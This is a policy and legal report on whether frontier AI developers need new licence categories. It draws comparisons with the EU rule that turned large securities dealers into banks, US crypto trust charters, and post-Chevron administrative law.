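# Licensing frontier AI developers: new regulatory categories or existing ones

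## Licence categories and what happens when a firm no longer fits one

Governments regulate many companies by category. A company that takes deposits is regulated as a bank, one that sells policies as an insurer, and one that carries passengers as a carrier, each under its own body of law. When a firm grows far beyond the size lawmakers had in mind, or starts to do something they never considered, its regulator has to decide whether an existing category still fits or the firm needs a new one. That decision has come up in finance, telecommunications and transport, and it now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time.

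A legal category determines who may enter a business, which duties apply, which authority supervises and how a firm leaves. A US bank needs a charter, or licence to operate as a bank, before it opens. It must then hold capital against losses and submit to examiners, and if it fails, a public receiver winds it up instead of a bankruptcy court. None of these rules apply to a software company. Anyone can found one by filing papers with a state, it follows the general law on contracts, fraud, tax and employment, and its owners can close it when they choose. Moving a firm from one category to another therefore changes the rules on entry, duties, supervision and exit together, even if only one of them was in dispute.

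### Licence, registration, designation and model approval

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act, defines "license" broadly enough to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and memberships (National Archives text). The definition of "licensing" in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) is just as broad, and includes granting, renewing, denying, suspending and withdrawing a license. Comparing regimes requires a narrower meaning, because a firm that must ask for permission is in a very different position from one that must only send in a form.

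A licence, in the narrow sense, is permission that a firm must hold before it carries on an activity, and that the regulator can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of the nuclear industry, where a company needs a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it.

Under a registration system, a firm must notify the authorities and meet set requirements, but it doesn't need permission first. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) gives the example of medical device companies, which must register their establishments and devices with the Food and Drug Administration. Registration can still work much like a licence, because an authority that can suspend a firm's registration can shut it out of the market. Hadfield's proposal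 for frontier models relies on this power. Developers would only have to disclose information, but commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model had a valid registration, so suspending the registration would work as an off-switch.

In designation, the authority acts first, officially deciding that a named firm or service belongs to a category with heavier duties. The EU AI Act has a version that applies to individual models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the European Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a particular general-purpose model belongs to the class with "systemic risk". The company that provides the model then takes on the heavier duties.

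Model approval is permission to release one particular AI model, as distinct from a licence that the developer holds. Aviation has long separated the two. As Mark and Scher explain, a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, while a production certificate approves the manufacture of copies. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, sketched a similar split for AI. Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, OpenAI would hold one to train a model there, and the finished model would need a further permission before customers could use it. Smith calls all of these licences, though only the permission for the finished model is a model approval. Most AI rules now in force require less than any of these, usually disclosure and reporting.

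### Outgrowing a status by size and by activity

A firm can outgrow its status through size alone, when it does the same work as before but its failure would do much more damage. A small lender's collapse hurts its customers, while a very large lender's collapse can freeze credit across an economy. Financial law handles this with triggers, which are facts such as assets, revenue or user numbers that put a firm in a category. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that many US financial institutions face different requirements depending on their size. This is entity-based regulation, where the rules depend on the characteristics of the company rather than on one product or use. Drug law instead attaches its requirements to each drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the difference by where the risk comes from. They argue that a medicine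 rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas a lapse inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight.

A firm of any size, even a start-up on its first day, can outgrow its status by doing something that the people who wrote the category did not have in mind. For instance, a chatbot that answers questions from the live web does part of what a search engine does, but also much that no search engine ever did.

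A frontier AI developer may outgrow existing licence categories in both its size and its activity. On size, Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies using one AI system, with billions of dollars of commerce passing through it each day. An attacker who planted malicious text in its training data, or on web pages that it reads, could make systems fail in many industries at once, even if the model had no special capacity to cause a catastrophe. On activity, Hadfield stresses that a large model's rules are found by trial and error in training, not written by a programmer, and that the developer itself cannot fully explain or predict the result. Researchers and regulators can buy a car and take it apart, but they cannot reproduce the largest AI models, which companies build behind trade secrecy. Some dangers do not come from a product at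 all. A developer might let a foreign state steal a valuable algorithm, or use a powerful model only internally, to trade on financial markets.

None of this proves that a new category is necessary. The system-wide failure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper is a thought experiment, and they note that many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. Scientists also disagree about the gravest risks. Hadfield cites Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who want governments to act on these risks immediately, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and considers such fears ridiculous.

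Hadfield found that AI developers in the United States faced only the registration required of any business, plus product rules where AI is part of something like a medical device. State laws add some duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists California's as the first state statute directed at frontier model developers. The statute requires developers above a revenue threshold to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counted three states with such laws by mid-2026 and described the federal government as regularly preventing model releases on criteria it had not specified. A company can thus have a model blocked even though it needs no licence to be a frontier developer and is still an ordinary company in law.

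### The regulator's four options

The quickest response is to interpret an existing category to include the firm, because no legislature has to act and the duties apply at once. The main drawback is a poor fit that the firm can challenge in court, since lawmakers chose both the words and the duties with other businesses in mind. The broader interpretation also applies to everyone else. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns against stretching terms this way in AI law. Some recommendation systems might fall under a law on autonomy or social impact even though they contain no clearly identifiable AI model, and the paper recommends covering them with an explicit provision without broadening the meaning of "model".

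Reclassification moves a firm from one existing category to a more heavily regulated one. The regulator can then use rules that have already been tested and that a supervisor already enforces. But all of the new category's rules apply, so the firm may take on duties for risks it doesn't have while the risks particular to it go unaddressed. Firms also have a reason to stay just below a known boundary. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that wherever the law uses training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) as a trigger, developers would have an incentive to account for compute in ways that keep a model under the threshold, and regulators would have to audit those accounts.

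A regulator can also leave the firm in its existing category and add a second regime for whatever the first one misses. This allows a closer fit, because the added rules can address one specific gap. The drawback is multi-regime coverage, which means that several sets of rules, often with different regulators, govern the firm at once. The firm may have to report one event twice, to authorities that define it differently, and each authority may assume that the other is watching. Ball and Ramakrishnan foresee that a model could be covered in one US state but not in another because the states answer technical questions about training compute differently, such as whether to count the compute used in a failed run.

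The remaining option is for the legislature to create a new category. This offers the best chance of duties that fit and is the most legally secure option. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a statute is harder to pass than an agency rule but open to fewer legal challenges. The main drawback is delay. Mark and Scher observe that governments have tended to act after a catastrophe. Their examples are the FAA, which the United States created in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, and the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform that Congress passed only after unemployment had peaked in the Great Recession.

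A new category can also become outdated. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform per second. Commercial machines soon passed that number, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. Legislatures can reduce this danger by writing a general definition into the statute and authorising an agency to update the details, but they then have to choose the agency. Smith found no federal agency that clearly suited this role for AI. The Commerce Department had experience with export controls on chips, and the Energy Department had national laboratories and supercomputers, but neither had been created for this role.

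### How far a US agency can stretch an old statute

A US agency has only the powers Congress has given it, so its freedom to read an old category broadly depends on how courts treat its reading. For forty years, courts gave agencies wide latitude under Chevron deference, named after a 1984 case about the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If it had, the judge had to follow Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

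The U.S. Supreme Court abolished that rule on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute about a fisheries regulation. The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to use their independent judgment about what a statute means. Judges no longer have to accept an agency's view just because the statute is ambiguous, though that view can still persuade them, especially where it rests on technical facts that the agency knows well.

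An example from the Institute for Law & AI shows how this affects a category. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower, and a manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous, deferred to the department and upheld the rule. Today, unless the court found that Congress had left the definition to the department, it would choose whichever of the two definitions was closer to the statute, and the department could well lose. The same change in how courts review agency definitions later decided a long dispute over the legal status of broadband.

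Agencies kept considerable authority after *Loper Bright*. *After Chevron* (2024), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, emphasises that courts still give weight to agencies' fact-finding and discretionary decisions. Older rulings that relied on Chevron also stand. Congress can still expressly instruct an agency to define a term, in which case the court checks only whether the agency stayed within the limits of that instruction. Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that judges would now play a commanding role in questions such as which rules will constrain AI. The Institute for Law & AI thinks she probably overstated this, because Congress can still delegate explicitly. Her warning has more force where Congress has said nothing about AI and an agency is relying on an old statute.

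The major questions doctrine is a separate and stricter limit. It requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance to show that Congress clearly granted that power, and a merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recounts that the Court in that case struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's Clean Power Plan, which would have cut emissions by shifting electricity generation between sources, because Congress had not clearly given the agency that power.

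The latest important test of the major questions doctrine was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute that allows a president to "regulate" importation. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that the words "regulate" and "importation" "cannot bear such weight". Six justices agreed that the statute gave no power to impose tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation, so the doctrine's exact reach is still unsettled.

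Roberts and the two justices who joined him on the major questions doctrine counted it against the government that no president had used the statute for tariffs in half a century. An agency that newly claimed authority over AI developers under a decades-old law would invite the same objection. Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme to approve the training and release of models would need new legislation. Their conclusion is strongest for controls that strict. An agency that extended an existing reporting duty to AI companies would run less risk under the doctrine, but it would still have to convince a judge that its reading of the law was the best one.

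### Five questions for each case

Banks, broadband providers, ride-hailing firms and AI developers have little in common as businesses. Five questions make their cases comparable.

1. What status did the firm have? The answer may be a licence, a registration or nothing beyond ordinary company law.
2. What did it outgrow? Its size may have changed, its activity may have been new, or both.
3. Who chose the new category, and on what authority? A legislature may have written it, an agency or a court may have found it in an old statute, or the firm may have applied for it.
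4. Which duties fitted and which did not? A duty fits if it addresses a risk that the firm actually creates and the firm is able to carry it out.
5. What followed? The firm may have complied, sued, rearranged its business to avoid the category, or left the market.

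## European investment firms that must become banks

The largest securities dealers in the European Union already held licences as investment firms under MiFID, the EU's main law on securities trading. In 2019 the EU legislature decided that such a dealer needs a bank licence once its assets average €30 billion, even if it has never taken a deposit or made a loan. It did this by widening the definition of a "credit institution", the EU's legal term for a bank. Because the legislature changed the definition itself, regulators did not have to reinterpret it, and the change avoided the doubts that surround new readings of old US statutes.

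### Why the EU moved large dealers into banking law

The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts the technical rules that put EU banking law into practice. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026) describes investment firms as ranging from one-person businesses to dealers large enough to endanger the financial system. Until 2021, these firms followed rules designed largely for banks. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2017)790* (2017), which accompanied the proposal for reform, explains that the rules suited investment firms poorly because they don't lend, so they run less risk that borrowers will default, and have no depositors who might withdraw money at short notice. It calls banks and investment firms "qualitatively different" but adds that they compete, because a bank may also sell investment services under its banking licence.

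The reform gave most investment firms their own, simpler capital rules, but legally reclassified the largest dealers as banks.

Brexit helps explain why. London dealers had served clients across the EU on their British licences, and after Brexit they needed a company licensed in the EU. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervised large banks, while national market authorities supervised investment firms of any size, so a group could choose its supervisor by choosing between a bank licence and an investment firm licence. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, GlobalCapital's *ECB to take over post-Brexit broker-dealer supervision* described the plan as closing a major loophole that relocating firms were likely to use.

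The groups that moved took different routes. The ECB (2019) reported that it had begun directly supervising subsidiaries of UBS, J.P. Morgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs that year, after Brexit relocations. On the ECB's July 2023 list of supervised companies, the main UBS, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs subsidiaries appear as ordinary banks. Dealers belonging to Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley are each listed as a "Class 1 investment firm", the label for a dealer that became a bank under the new law.

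### The €30 billion test

Only two activities bring an investment firm within the test. One is dealing on own account, which means trading with the firm's own money, for instance by buying bonds from a client and holding them until it finds another buyer. The other is underwriting or placing securities on a firm commitment basis, which means promising to take whatever an issuer cannot sell to investors. Both put securities on the firm's own balance sheet, so it loses money if their prices fall. The ECB (2021) justified the new status by saying that such firms face credit and market risk in a similar way to banks. A fund manager can manage far more than €30 billion without meeting the test, because the EBA's method excludes assets that a firm manages or keeps safe for clients.

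The threshold itself is in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/2034* (2019). A firm must apply for a bank licence no later than the day on which its average monthly total assets, taken over 12 consecutive months, reach €30 billion. Averaging prevents one unusually busy month from changing a firm's legal category. To save work, the EBA proposes that firms value their assets only at the end of each quarter and estimate the months between by drawing a straight line:

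assets in month *t* = *A*₀ + *t* × (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / 3

Here *A*₀ is the value at the end of the previous quarter, *A*₁ is the value at the end of the current one, and *t* is 1, 2 or 3. Suppose a dealer's assets have been steady at €24 billion and then start to grow by €1 billion a month. They reach €30 billion after six months, but their 12-month average is only €27.75 billion after nine. At the end of the year the average is €30.5 billion, and the firm must have applied. Its supervisor will have expected this, because investment firms in these businesses report their monthly assets every quarter once those assets average €5 billion.

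The firm may keep trading while it waits for a decision. The European Parliament and Council also told authorities to keep the procedure as simple as possible and to reuse information from the firm's existing licence. A firm that passes the threshold and keeps trading without the required authorisation risks a penalty. A firm takes much longer to leave the category on grounds of size than to enter it, because an authority may withdraw the bank licence for that reason only after the firm's average has stayed below the threshold for five consecutive years.

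In the euro area the application goes to the ECB, which then supervises the new bank directly if it counts as "significant" and otherwise leaves it to national supervisors. The law firm A&O Shearman's note *ECB becomes new supervisor for systemic investment firms* points out that assets of €30 billion are one marker of significance, so most firms that become banks under the law can expect direct ECB supervision.

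### Adding up the companies in a group

The Directive also applies a group test to firms with less than €30 billion in assets. Without it, a dealer with €36 billion could avoid the threshold by dividing its business among three companies with €12 billion each. The test adds together the assets of all companies in the group that have less than €30 billion each and carry on either of the two activities. If the total averages €30 billion or more, every investment firm among them must apply for a bank licence.

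Take a dealer in Frankfurt with €22 billion in assets, and two sister companies that also deal on own account, one in Paris with €9 billion and one in Dublin with €5 billion. All the figures are 12-month averages. The simple sum is €36 billion, but some of that is money the companies owe one another. If the Frankfurt firm has lent €2 billion to Paris, and Paris has lent €1 billion to Dublin, the EBA's formula removes both loans:

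(22 − 2) + (9 − 1) + 5 = €33 billion

The total is above €30 billion, so all three firms must apply to become banks, including the one in Dublin with €5 billion. If the loans within the group had been €7 billion, the total would have been €29 billion and none would have had to apply.

The group test originally counted companies anywhere in the world. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) narrowed it to companies established in the EU, including their branches and subsidiaries abroad, and to EU branches of the group's foreign companies. If the company with €9 billion is in New York, has no EU branch and belongs directly to the group's American parent, its assets are not counted. The Frankfurt firm's loan to it still counts, because the formula deducts only loans between companies included in the test. The total is therefore 22 + 5 = €27 billion, and neither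 European firm has to become a bank. The New York company's assets would count if the Frankfurt firm owned it.

The narrower test is easier to calculate, and it prevents a European firm's status from changing because of business that an American parent runs elsewhere. But it also lets an international group stay under the threshold by holding more of its trades in a company outside the EU that no European firm owns. Central Banking's *ECB takes over supervision of largest EU investment firms* reported that when the regime began in June 2021, the ECB warned firms that pose systemic risk not to change their structure to escape the rules.

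### Bank capital rules from €15 billion

An investment firm can become subject to bank capital rules well before it needs a bank licence. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2033* (2019), a firm that deals on its own account or underwrites financial instruments must follow these rules, while keeping its existing licence, if its consolidated assets average at least €15 billion over 12 months. Commodity dealers, investment funds and insurers are exempt. The rules also apply through a group test, which works like the one for a bank licence but uses a threshold of €15 billion instead of €30 billion. An authority can also designate some individual firms with assets above €5 billion. A firm stops being subject to the rules once it has been below the thresholds for 12 months.

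The €15 billion test excludes subsidiaries outside the EU that carry on the two activities, while the €30 billion group test includes them if a European company in the group owns them.

In the example, the Frankfurt firm with €22 billion was already in this tier, so a bank licence would change little about the capital it must hold. Its sister firms had less than €15 billion between them and could use the simpler rules for ordinary investment firms, but they would go straight from those rules to full bank status because of their group's size. The EBA considers such a jump unlikely, but its draft rules provide for it.

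### The firms that changed category

Existing firms were due to apply by 27 December 2020, six months before the new regime took effect, and the ECB expected to add the first former investment firms to its list of banks in the second half of 2021. But A&O Shearman found that no licence had been granted by 1 February 2022. The group test was one cause of uncertainty, because the EBA did not publish its first method for the calculation until December 2021. In the meantime, it asked authorities not to prioritise enforcement against firms that needed the method to tell whether they had passed €30 billion.

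By July 2023 the ECB's list of banks under its direct supervision included Citigroup Global Markets Europe in Germany, with assets of €75 billion to €100 billion, and BofA Securities Europe in France, with €30 billion to €50 billion. It also included Morgan Stanley Europe, as part of a German-based group with €50 billion to €75 billion, and two French firms, Portzamparc, which belongs to BNP Paribas, and ProCapital, which belongs to Crédit Mutuel. The two French firms are much smaller than the American dealers, so the group test is the most likely reason they were listed.

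In August 2026 the EBA counted ten firms that had become banks in this way and six in the €15 billion tier. Its earlier work, using the worldwide group test, had identified 19 firms above €30 billion. The EBA links the lower number to the narrower test that replaced the worldwide one. Some groups may also have reduced or moved their assets, but the EBA gives no breakdown that would show whether they did.

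The main change for the dealers that changed category was their supervisor. They followed bank capital rules both before and after the reform. The EBA lists only a few other material differences between a bank of this kind and a firm in the €15 billion tier. Some countries tax banks at a different rate or apply stricter company law to them. Banks must also contribute to deposit guarantee schemes, which repay customers when a bank fails, and they can borrow from the central bank.

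### A bank licence for a firm without deposits

The duty to join a deposit guarantee scheme is the clearest example of how a bank licence can be a poor fit for a dealer. These schemes protect depositors, and a pure dealer has no depositors.

Another objection is that the total-assets trigger, like the spending triggers in some AI laws, is easy to check but measures risk only roughly. A market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at all times, might buy €10 billion of shares and sell futures contracts of the same value. Its assets rise by about €10 billion, but a fall in share prices costs it little because it gains on the futures what it loses on the shares. The EBA acknowledges that the €30 billion line separates firms by assets alone, without distinguishing dealers that resemble traditional banks from those that do not.

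The case for bank supervision rests on other risks. A dealer's failure can bring down several banks if they have lent heavily to it, and a dealer with a large book of complex derivatives can spread losses to its counterparties. Banking supervisors have experience with both problems, and with groups that arrange a trade in one country and record it in another. These are good reasons to put some large dealers under a banking supervisor, but the risks depend on a dealer's connections and positions, which may be more dangerous at a firm with €29 billion in assets than at one with €31 billion.

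In response, the 2024 revision added a waiver. A firm that reaches the threshold must still apply for a bank licence, but when it applies it can ask the authority to let it remain an investment firm. The authority must consider the structure of the group and where it books its trades, the nature and complexity of the firm's business, and the danger it poses to the financial system. The EBA gives an opinion within a month. If the authority departs from that opinion, it must give reasons, and the EBA publishes both documents. The authority must reassess its decision every three years.

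Under the EBA's draft criteria, a dealer is more likely to get a waiver if it hedges its positions so fully that little market risk remains. It is less likely to get one if it underwrites extensively, books trades between group companies opaquely or owes large debts to banks. A large volume of trading on its own books on behalf of clients also counts against it, since those clients could lose money directly if the dealer failed. The draft makes an allowance for debts to a clearing member, a bank that settles the dealer's trades through a clearing house, because such debts can be a normal part of the service.

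The EBA considered automatically refusing the waiver to any firm that authorities had already identified as systemically important. It rejected the idea partly because the legislature had listed several factors, and an automatic refusal would let one of them decide the matter. The banking supervisor decides on the waiver, but in some countries a different authority identifies systemically important investment firms, so an automatic refusal would also in effect have given that authority the decision.

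A firm above €15 billion that obtains a waiver still follows bank capital rules, but it does not need a bank licence and stays with its existing supervisor. Firms that have already become banks can also apply to return to their former category. The EBA (2026) took comments on the draft criteria until 25 November 2026, and it must report to the Commission by the end of 2028 on how authorities have used the waiver.

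## Crypto firms: bank charters, a stablecoin licence and double licensing

The EU turned its largest securities dealers into banks by changing the legal definition of a bank. In the United States, crypto firms have asked to become banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, relies on a statute from 1864 to admit them, and opponents have been challenging its reading of that statute in court since 2018. Congress has meanwhile created a separate licence for issuing stablecoins, which are digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The EU also wrote a new law for crypto firms, but some of them still need a second authorisation under payments law.

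### The charter plan for firms without deposits

The OCC's first attempt concerned financial technology firms in general, such as online lenders and payment processors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Circuit Dismisses New York State Challenge to OCC’s Fintech Charter Authority* (2021), these firms could generally operate only in states where they had registered, and each state had its own rules. A national bank charter would free a firm from much of this, because federal law overrides many state licensing and consumer protection rules for national banks.

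The National Bank Act lets the OCC charter companies to carry on "the business of banking". Under a regulation the OCC adopted in 2003, a special-purpose bank needed to do only one of three things to qualify: receive deposits, pay checks or lend money. The OCC took these functions from a provision about which offices count as bank branches, according to its *National Bank Chartering* (2026). On this reading, a company that lends its investors' money online is in the business of banking even if it takes no deposits. In July 2018 the OCC decided to accept charter applications from such firms.

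State regulators, who stood to lose authority and fees, sued. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2018), filed by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), attacked the plan as a national bank charter for companies that were not banks. A federal court in Washington dismissed that case as premature. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervised about 600 financial companies that were not banks, won a ruling in 2019 from a federal district judge in New York that the business of banking requires taking deposits. The OCC had asked for deference under the Chevron rule, which still applied then, but the judge found no ambiguity that would require it. The ruling drew on nineteenth-century dictionaries and the later history of the Act, and it set aside the 2003 regulation for every financial technology applicant that did not accept deposits.

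The OCC appealed, and in June 2021 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the decision in *Lacewell v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* because New York lacked standing, the constitutional rule that a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury. New York feared that federal law would override its own and that it would lose the annual assessments companies paid for their supervision. According to Justia's summary of the case (2021), the first injury could not arise until a firm under New York's jurisdiction applied for or received a charter, and the second was no more certain. Nobody had applied, so the judges ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. They expressly took no view on whether a bank must take deposits.

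The OCC kept its regulation, but no firm could safely rely on it. The first company to apply would give the states the injury they had lacked, and would then have to defend its charter in court. Figure Technologies, an online financial services company, tried to reduce that risk by proposing a national bank that would take deposits from institutions but would not have federal deposit insurance. The state supervisors sued over that application too, calling it an effort to escape the 2019 ruling.

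### How crypto firms came to use the trust charter

Crypto firms entered banking through another type of charter, the national trust charter, which Congress had expressly recognised. A trust company holds and manages property for someone else's benefit, for example by administering an estate. It is a fiduciary, so the law obliges it to put the client's interests first. American Banker's *Is the OCC stretching trust charters too far?* traces the history. State-chartered companies already did this work in the nineteenth century, but national banks could not do it until Congress allowed them to in 1913. When the OCC later tried to charter a national bank that did only trust work, a federal court rejected the attempt. Congress responded in 1978 by amending the National Bank Act to provide that a national bank is not unlawfully constituted merely because the OCC has limited it to the operations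 of "a trust company and activities related thereto".

The OCC now supervises about 60 national trust banks, most of them without deposit insurance. Much of their business is custody, and they hold nearly $2 trillion in assets for customers. An ordinary custodian stores an asset and follows the owner's instructions. It exercises no discretion, so the OCC generally does not regard it as a fiduciary.

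Crypto firms, too, wanted to offer custody. Anyone who obtains the secret key to a digital coin can spend it, and professional investors wanted a regulated company to hold their keys. In January 2021, Anchorage Digital, a crypto custodian with a trust charter from South Dakota, became the first crypto firm with a national one. Duke University's *Why the OCC’s Stablecoin Charter Push Is Illegal* (2026), a critical account of these charters, reports that Anchorage could continue its existing business nationwide under one federal supervisor. That business included "staking", or pledging customers' coins to help run a blockchain in return for a reward. Anchorage did not have to follow all the rules for insured banks, and it agreed its minimum capital and liquidity individually with the OCC.

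The legal basis was Interpretive Letter 1176, which the OCC's chief lawyer, Jonathan Gould, wrote that month. Gould concluded that trust banks could offer custody without acting as fiduciaries. Matt Bisanz, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, read the letter more broadly. He told American Banker that it means a trust bank can qualify through activities that only state law treats as fiduciary, and that the OCC can add to the federal list of fiduciary activities and could even let trust banks engage in the business of banking.

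Two more crypto companies, Paxos and Protego, received conditional approvals in 2021, meaning they had to meet further requirements before they could open. Protego failed to do so, and its approval expired in 2023. By then the OCC had new leaders, who largely stopped using the letter but never withdrew it. Gould later returned to run the agency as Comptroller. On December 12, 2025, the OCC conditionally approved five trust banks: First National Digital Currency Bank (which belongs to the stablecoin issuer Circle), Ripple National Trust Bank, BitGo Bank & Trust, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos Trust Company. The same day, the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA, 2025), a trade association of small banks, objected that the OCC had no statutory authority to widen trust powers in this way.

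### What a trust bank gains and what it avoids

A national trust charter overrides many state laws and gives a firm the standing of a federally supervised bank. It may also help the firm gain access to the Federal Reserve's payment systems, which would let it settle payments without going through another bank. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed a limited "payment account" for this purpose. It based the proposal on a design that paid no interest, gave no access to emergency loans and tightly restricted overnight balances.

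The charter also spares the firm many duties. A typical trust bank pays no deposit insurance premiums and is not subject to the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires banks to serve the communities where they do business. The stress tests and limits on speculative trading introduced after the 2008 financial crisis generally do not apply. The Federal Reserve usually does not supervise a trust bank's parent company, although it does supervise the parents of ordinary banks.

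Some of these exemptions make sense. A custodian that holds no deposits doesn't need deposit insurance, and in this respect the trust charter fits custodians better than the EU's bank licence fits securities dealers. The lack of supervision of the parent company is harder to defend, because a crypto group may own an exchange, a lender and a trust bank, and losses in one can spread to the others. The OCC also appears to have little recent experience of winding up the kind of institution it now charters. The ICBA says the OCC has not managed the receivership of an uninsured bank in nearly a century.

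Eugene Ludwig, a former Comptroller of the Currency, is more favourable. He told American Banker that these companies had gone without regulation, and that bringing them under a federal supervisor could be "a very good thing". But he also said the main issue is whether regulators supervise trust banks as rigorously as other national banks doing the same work.

### The 2026 chartering rule

The OCC's own regulation posed a problem for the new charters. Since 2003 it had required a special-purpose bank doing anything other than "fiduciary activities" to receive deposits, pay checks or lend money. A company that only stores bitcoin on its customers' instructions is not a fiduciary and does none of these things, so on a literal reading it could not be a national bank.

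The OCC maintained that it had never applied this sentence to trust banks. To remove the doubt, it replaced "fiduciary activities" with the wording of the 1978 amendment, "the operations of a trust company and activities related thereto". The change took effect on April 1, 2026. The bitcoin custodian can now qualify without performing any of the three banking functions, as long as custody is part of a trust company's operations or related to them.

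In the preamble to the rule, the OCC said it was neither expanding nor contracting its authority. It left open the most important question, which is whether a trust bank must act as a fiduciary at all. One commenter who supported the rule asked the agency to confirm that it need not, and the agency declined. *OCC clarifies scope of activities permissible for national trust banks*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Polk, predicts that the question will come up when a company with no fiduciary business applies. The OCC also refused to define which activities are "related" to those of a trust company, and said it would decide application by application.

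That gives one official wide discretion. The Duke University article cites World Liberty Financial, a crypto venture in which President Trump's family has a financial stake. In January 2026, one of its subsidiaries applied for a trust charter so that it could issue and hold the venture's stablecoin. The Comptroller has little protection against dismissal by the president, so Gould could lose the job by refusing the application. A clearer statutory test would leave less to the Comptroller's judgement, though the conflict of interest would remain.

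### The arguments in *ICBA v. OCC*

On October 2, 2026, the ICBA sued the OCC and Gould in the federal district court in Washington. It challenged the new rule, the OCC's February 2026 conditional approval of Protego's second application, and Interpretive Letter 1176. The National Law Review reports that, by the ICBA's count, the OCC had approved or conditionally approved 21 national trust banks under the Trump administration, at least 13 of them involving crypto companies.

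The ICBA argues that Congress has authorised only three kinds of national bank: ordinary banks that take deposits, "bankers' banks" that serve other banks, and trust banks that exercise fiduciary powers. In its view, the OCC has invented a fourth, which neither takes deposits nor acts as a fiduciary but can still run a large financial business. The ICBA says the 1978 amendment cannot support such a bank because it gave the OCC no new power to grant charters, and only confirmed that a national bank remains lawful when the OCC limits it to trust work. It relies on a 1979 appeals court decision, *National State Bank of Elizabeth v. Smith*, which it reads as tying the words "trust company" to fiduciary powers. Under the major questions doctrine, it adds, the OCC cannot read such a broad new power into a decades-old statute without clear permission from Congress.

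Other critics focus on the word "related". The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, says that related activities may supplement a trust business but cannot replace it. Arthur Wilmarth, a banking law scholar at George Washington University, argues that the OCC is combining the wide powers of a charter for the business of banking with the light duties of a trust company charter. In his view, a company with the first charter must meet the obligations of an ordinary national bank, and one with the second must do trust work.

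The OCC had already answered many of these points in the preamble to its rule. Its main argument rests on Congress's choice of words in the 1978 amendment, which refers to a "trust company", while the provision giving national banks their fiduciary powers uses "fiduciary". Another banking statute mentions institutions that act in a "trust or fiduciary capacity", which would be redundant if the two words meant the same thing. The OCC concludes that a trust company's operations must include more than fiduciary work. It concedes that the heading of the fiduciary provision is "Trust Powers", but replies that a heading cannot override the text.

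The OCC says that the court in the 1979 case had to decide only whether one charter, covering the work of a bank's trust department, was valid, and that its remarks on the outer limits of the law are therefore not binding. The agency also distinguishes the provision that lets it limit a bank to trust company operations from the provisions that give the bank its powers. It argues that a trust bank is still a national bank and can offer services such as custody under the general power to engage in the business of banking.

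*Bank Regulatory News And Trends*, by Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026) of the law firm DLA Piper, adds a practical problem for the ICBA. State law often lets a trust company and its client agree to waive some fiduciary duties, so it can be hard to tell whether a given service is fiduciary, and a test that depends on that distinction would be hard to apply.

The OCC's case is strongest on custody. Trust banks have long offered custody without acting as fiduciaries, and a court that accepted the ICBA's narrowest reading would cast doubt on a large business outside crypto. The case for Protego is weaker. According to the complaint, the company plans platforms for custody, trading, lending and borrowing, as well as services to issuers of digital assets, but would act as a fiduciary only in certain ancillary services. A trading platform is hard to describe as "related" to a trust business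 if the trust business is the smaller part.

A court could therefore uphold the rule but strike down the Protego charter. The OCC argues that even if its critics are right about the statute, a regulation that copies the statute's words cannot be wrong, because it will mean whatever the courts say the statute means. To strike down the Protego approval, a court would have to decide what those words allow. The OCC can no longer ask courts to defer to its reading, and it accepts in the rule's preamble that judges must reach their own view.

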